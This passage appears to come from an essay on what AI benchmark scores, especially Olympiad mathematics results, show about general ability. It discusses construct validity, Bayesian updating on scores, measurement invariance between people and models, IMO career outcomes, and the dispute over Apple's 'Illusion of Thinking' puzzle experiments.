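Real comparisons include much such growth. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. One of its benchmarks includes results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer of these two would score higher on nearly any test. Comparing only models of similar age and size would remove much of this effect, but some companies' models may still be better than others' at everything.

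Larger models may also have a real general ability that comes from more pretraining on all kinds of text. This would be the deep world, but mathematical training still might not be what improved their programming. Human test scores show a similar pattern. A single factor often accounts for about half the variance, but practising one test doesn't necessarily improve a person's scores on the others.

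Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent world in a smaller, borderline significant component. It separated models good at working with software but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. Claude models were at the software end and several OpenAI models at the other, which matched Anthropic's focus on programming at the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has since earned full marks on the 2026 IMO, so the weakness in mathematics didn't last. Correlations can't show whether it improved because Anthropic trained on more mathematics or because of other work.

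Epoch AI suggests distinguishing the two worlds by testing models on something unusual that they can't have been trained on, and checking whether the scores still follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

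## What a benchmark score is evidence for

Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores, although only one of them contains a general ability. Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models, because nobody can measure mathematical ability directly, as one can height. They call such a quantity a construct. A test's construct validity is the degree to which its scores support a claim about the construct.

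A broad claim based on an Olympiad score depends on a chain of inferences:

| Claim | What it adds to the line above |
|---|---|
| The model scored 42 points on the 2026 IMO | Nothing yet, apart from trust in the marking |
| It would do well on other IMO papers | These six problems are typical of the rest |
| It is good at mathematical reasoning | Olympiad problems cover the important kinds of reasoning |
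| Mathematicians can rely on it in their work | Their work resembles the test in the ways that matter |

A score on one IMO paper is uncertain evidence of how a model would do on others, mainly because each paper has only six problems. Whether it is evidence of wider mathematical ability depends on what the problems leave out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, where contestants can't use calculators. Setters therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score doesn't predict how well a model will do with larger numbers. The IMO similarly leaves out calculus and the work of finding a good question.

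The last step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO but claimed to prove about 62% of the false statements in BrokenArXiv. A mathematician who expected the model to notice a false lemma because of its contest score would usually have been wrong.

Comparing scores across tests can help establish what a score measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates two standard requirements with mathematics benchmarks. If MATH, the AIME and FrontierMath all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). Their scores should also agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI found rank correlations of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which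 is good convergence but weak discrimination. Mathematics benchmarks evidently measure something in common, but much of it may not be specific to mathematics.

### How often benchmarks support their claims

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how well researchers justify their claims about what published benchmarks measure. They searched 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

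| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, meaning experts disagree about what the term covers or have not clearly defined it. Only 35.2% of the articles compared their results with those of similar benchmarks.

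These figures describe what articles report, so a benchmark with no stated evidence may still be valid. The 53.4% could also be too high, since it counts articles whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. Agreement between two reviewers reading the same article averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and MathArena, which appeared in 2025.

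Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to be generally valid as a test of the kind of problem it contains, although contamination has probably raised its scores. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. The same caution applies to the Olympiad results, because a test can measure success on its own kind of problem well and still give weak support to a broader claim.

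### Comparing two explanations of full marks

Probability can show how weak or strong that support is. Take two explanations of a perfect IMO score. One is that the model has a broad mathematical ability, which would also work on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The other is technique coverage alone, which would let the model use the techniques it has met only in familiar ways. The rule for updating is

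odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the ability is broad) / P(result if there is only technique coverage)

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a model is equally likely to have broad ability or technique coverage alone. It would get full marks with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If it does get full marks, the odds of broad ability rise from 1 to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

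Suppose the model also succeeds at a kind of task that nobody prepared it for. A broadly able model would do this with probability 0.5, and a model without broad ability with probability 0.1. If the two results are independent under each explanation, the odds that the model is broadly able rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, a probability of about 88%.

| Evidence | If the ability is broad | If there is only technique coverage | Probability of broad ability |
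|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| Full marks at the IMO | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Success at the unfamiliar task as well | 0.5 | 0.1 | 88% |

Passing the unfamiliar task changes the estimate much more than full marks do, although even a broadly able model would fail that task half the time. A result is informative when the rival explanation makes it unlikely, and in this example the rival explanation makes full marks likely. If the model had failed the unfamiliar task, the odds would have been 1.5 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.83, and the probability that it is broadly able would have fallen to 45%.

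A second perfect score would add little evidence, because it isn't independent of the first. A model that knew enough techniques for one exam paper will probably get a perfect score on the next one too. If the probabilities for the second paper are 0.95 and 0.85, the estimate rises only from 60% to 63%.

The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who initially gave broad ability a 20% chance would reach 27% after the IMO and 65% after the unfamiliar task. The calculation assumes that one of the two explanations is true. A model might instead be flexible throughout mathematics but not outside it, and success at an unfamiliar mathematical task wouldn't rule that out.

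The psychologist Paul Meehl similarly argued that scientific theories should face "grave danger" of refutation. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to claims that language models have human-like personalities. Personality questionnaires often pair a statement such as "I am talkative" with its opposite, such as "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every statement scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second. Its average of 3 is close to the human average, but that match is no evidence of a personality.

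An Olympiad proof is much harder to get right by accident than a questionnaire average. In mathematics, the main alternative to generalisation is therefore thorough preparation rather than luck. The best tests of that explanation are problems where preparation would help least.

### The same score for a person and a machine

A student with an IMO gold medal can usually do many other things in mathematics. People expect the same of a model with the same score, but that expectation is justified only if the test measures the same abilities in both.

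Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A test has it if people with equal ability have the same chances of each score, whatever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Equal scores on one exam may not predict how two solvers will compare on another. Suppose an exam has one problem that needs a long calculation and another that needs a short, clever idea. A student has a 30% chance of solving the first and a 60% chance of solving the second, while a model's chances are 70% and 20%. Each solves 0.9 problems on average. But the student would average 0.6 and the model 1.4 on an exam with two long calculations, and 1.2 and 0.4 on one with two problems that need clever ideas.

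There are signs of such differences in practice. In 2025, the gold-medal models used paragraphs of algebra to prove a step in Problem 1 that a person can prove in one sentence. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes earlier findings that the order of difficulty of exam questions is often much the same for models as for humans, but that this varies widely between subjects and tests.

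Invariance can fail even when only the language of a question changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares mathematics word problems in English with versions in ten other languages. On average, 48.3% of the problems were significantly easier or harder in the other language than expected from the models' overall results.

Failures on personality questionnaires have been more dramatic. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study in which models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. This result is weaker evidence about mathematics, because a valid proof is valid whether a person or a model wrote it. But the proof may imply different things about a model's other abilities than about a person's.

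### What IMO scores predict about people

For people, there is good evidence that IMO scores predict later work. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. About 22% of them went on to earn a doctorate in mathematics. After allowing for country and year, each additional point out of 42 was associated with:

- a chance of a mathematics doctorate that was 1 percentage point higher
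- 2.6% more mathematical publications
- 4.3% more citations

Points on the harder problems predicted more than points on the easier ones. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. This ratio is imprecise because only about nine contestants, roughly 0.2%, won the medal.

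Agarwal and Gaule did not assume a link between contest scores and later success, and they recognise much the same differences between contests and research that mathematicians raised in 2025. They also suggest that a high score might help to cause later success by making students more confident or getting them into better universities.

Even among people, the same score doesn't always predict the same career. Olympiad contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally high-scoring contestants from rich countries. Differences in opportunity probably explain part of the gap, but Agarwal and Gaule also consider that contestants from low-income countries may have trained more intensively for the contest. In that case, the same score would reflect a lower level of general mathematical ability.

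Students differ from one another in how they prepare, but a model differs from any of them far more. Chollet's comparison of learners suggests that a model with far more practice than a student might reach the same score while being less able to adapt quickly, an ability that is also useful in research.

Memory and speed also affect what the score is evidence for. A contestant can remember only so many theorems and has an hour and a half per problem, so people who quickly see what matters have an advantage. A model may have seen most published Olympiad solutions in training, and it can explore many approaches in that time. Its score may therefore be weaker evidence of its ability to see what matters. But not all the differences make a model's score less promising, because these advantages could also help it in research, where knowing the literature is valuable.

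The link between contests and research also depends on abilities that every contestant has and the exam therefore doesn't test. Any medallist can remember last month's work, learn a new field over several years and ask a colleague for help. Agarwal and Gaule compared people who shared these abilities, so their results can't show what an IMO score predicts when they are missing. Kimi K3 reached a gold-level contest score but failed at First Proof, which shows that a high contest score doesn't always come with success at research.

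Researchers could look for a similar link among models by comparing IMO scores with later research results. They would first have to decide what counts as a separate model. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which are variants of a few originals and therefore not independent cases.

### Failures caused by the test

A low score should be interpreted as carefully as a high one, because a system's performance on a particular occasion can fall short of its competence, meaning what it is able to do. A student who knows how to multiply can still copy a digit wrongly or run out of time. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games understated its competence because the software kept discarding its reasoning.

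People can use this distinction to excuse any failure. The claim that a model has a competence the test didn't reveal is useful only if it leads to a prediction. For example, if a length limit caused the failure, the model should succeed once researchers remove the limit.

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, a month before the gold-medal announcements. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models failed completely on simple puzzles once they became large enough. The researchers, who worked at Apple, chose puzzles because they could change a puzzle's size without changing its rules and could check every move with a program.

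| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers change places along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
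| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of different sizes, with 25 attempts at each size. Ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions, or better, on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones. On larger puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero, which for Tower of Hanoi happened at around eight disks.

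Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help, even though they then only had to carry it out. The number of moves alone couldn't explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

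### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed most of the collapse to the test. One objection concerned length. At about 10 tokens per move, the full list for Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks takes

10 × (2¹² − 1) = 40,950 tokens

which fits within a limit of 64,000. With 13 disks, it takes 81,910 and doesn't fit. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens.

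A more damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot all cross safely in a boat that holds three people. A model would fail such a puzzle whether or not it could reason, so the failure is not evidence either way.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They argued that their main result still held because the models had failed on much smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before any limit. Lawsen had also conceded that the collapse came well before the token limits, and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the start of the list.

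Lawsen also took the correct programs as a sign that the models understood the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues replied that standard solutions are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model could follow the steps itself. Their reply is convincing for Tower of Hanoi, whose program appears in many textbooks. But their test measures a narrower ability than the paper's title suggests, and someone who only needs the puzzle solved will care more about whether the model can write the program.

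Accumulated mistakes could also explain the puzzle results, as they could the OMEGA results, but a constant error rate per move doesn't fit well. A model that solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time makes a mistake on about 0.17% of its moves. At that rate, it would still solve the eight-disk puzzle 66% of the time. The models did far worse, so they must have become less reliable at individual moves as the puzzle grew.

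Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out slips by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, which removes the randomness from its answers. The model still failed at the eight-disk puzzle, which it had solved 18.2% of the time with the usual randomness. This shows that random choices weren't the main cause of its failures. The model could still have made repeated mistakes of other kinds, because its most probable move can also be wrong.

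### An outside test of both explanations

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanations on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. This should have prevented the failures if long answers had caused them, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model worked together, they began to struggle at only four disks, and they often made legal moves back and forth without solving the puzzle.

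River Crossing gave the opposite result. When tested only on solvable puzzles, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs in a boat that holds three. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings, but the larger boat makes it easy because the solver can repeat one safe pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that both sides were partly right. Their test is strong evidence that output limits were not the main cause of the Tower of Hanoi failures, though it covers one model, with ten attempts per puzzle. It also shows that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

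The dispute gives little reason to doubt the Olympiad results announced a month later. An Olympiad proof rarely requires hundreds of exact moves, so a model could be good at finding proofs and poor at carrying out a long procedure. For the same reason, a gold medal doesn't show that a model can follow a simple method reliably for 255 steps. The models in these experiments are also more than a year older than those that got full marks in 2026.

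### The general case against benchmarks

Some critics reject benchmark scores as a measure of generalisable ability altogether. They were making this argument in early 2025, before any model had won an IMO gold medal, and it has four main parts:

1. Developers choose data and designs that raise scores on well-known benchmarks, so the scores stop being a fair sample of what a model can do.
2. Few benchmarks come with evidence that their scores predict success at useful tasks.
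3. A task that requires understanding from a person may not require it from a machine, as chess programs showed.
4. Models often fail when someone makes a small, irrelevant change to a problem, so they have probably learned superficial patterns and not the structure of the problem.

The critics expected reasoning models to share these weaknesses, because training on worked reasoning could teach a model to imitate the steps without learning why they are valid.

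The first two points are well supported. The MuSR results showed that a model can improve on a whole benchmark without improving on a related one, and the review of 445 benchmarks found that many give no evidence of validity. Both points are weaker against a new IMO paper marked by experts than against an old public test with numerical answers, because developers can prepare for the type of problem but not for the problems themselves, and a grader can check whether each step of a proof follows.

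The third point is true, but it shows only that a high score could have an unexpected cause. A critic would still need to explain how superficial patterns produce complete, valid proofs of new statements. Training on closely related problems could explain some of these proofs, but this explanation becomes less plausible as the problems become less similar to the training data. ProofCouncil's new argument about a random process is hard to explain this way, even though it relied on a known lemma.

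The evidence for the fourth point needs the same scrutiny, because a test designed to make models fail is also a benchmark. Its items can be faulty, as the impossible river crossings were, and its results can go out of date. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al.) found that adding irrelevant information to school word problems lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, but by only 17 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A 17-point drop is still a serious weakness, but such a large difference between models suggests that the weakness isn't a fixed property of language models.

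The critics' doubts about reasoning models also implied that success in contests would not carry over to harder, less familiar work. They were too pessimistic about the best systems at First Proof, whose success did carry over to research mathematics, but right about Kimi K3, whose success did not. As the critics would expect, a contest score alone was a poor guide to which models would succeed at research.

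Defenders of benchmarks can also point out that a score may be useful for comparing models even if nobody knows exactly what it measures. For example, models kept almost the same ranking on the re-made ImageNet test, although their accuracy fell. Sühr and colleagues accept this defence for models trained on the same data. They go too far in calling the accuracy figures essentially meaningless, because accuracy on the new test had a close linear relationship to accuracy on the old one. But they are right that stable rankings among similar models don't justify comparisons between models and people. A model that outscores most medallists on one kind of problem may still do worse than them on another.
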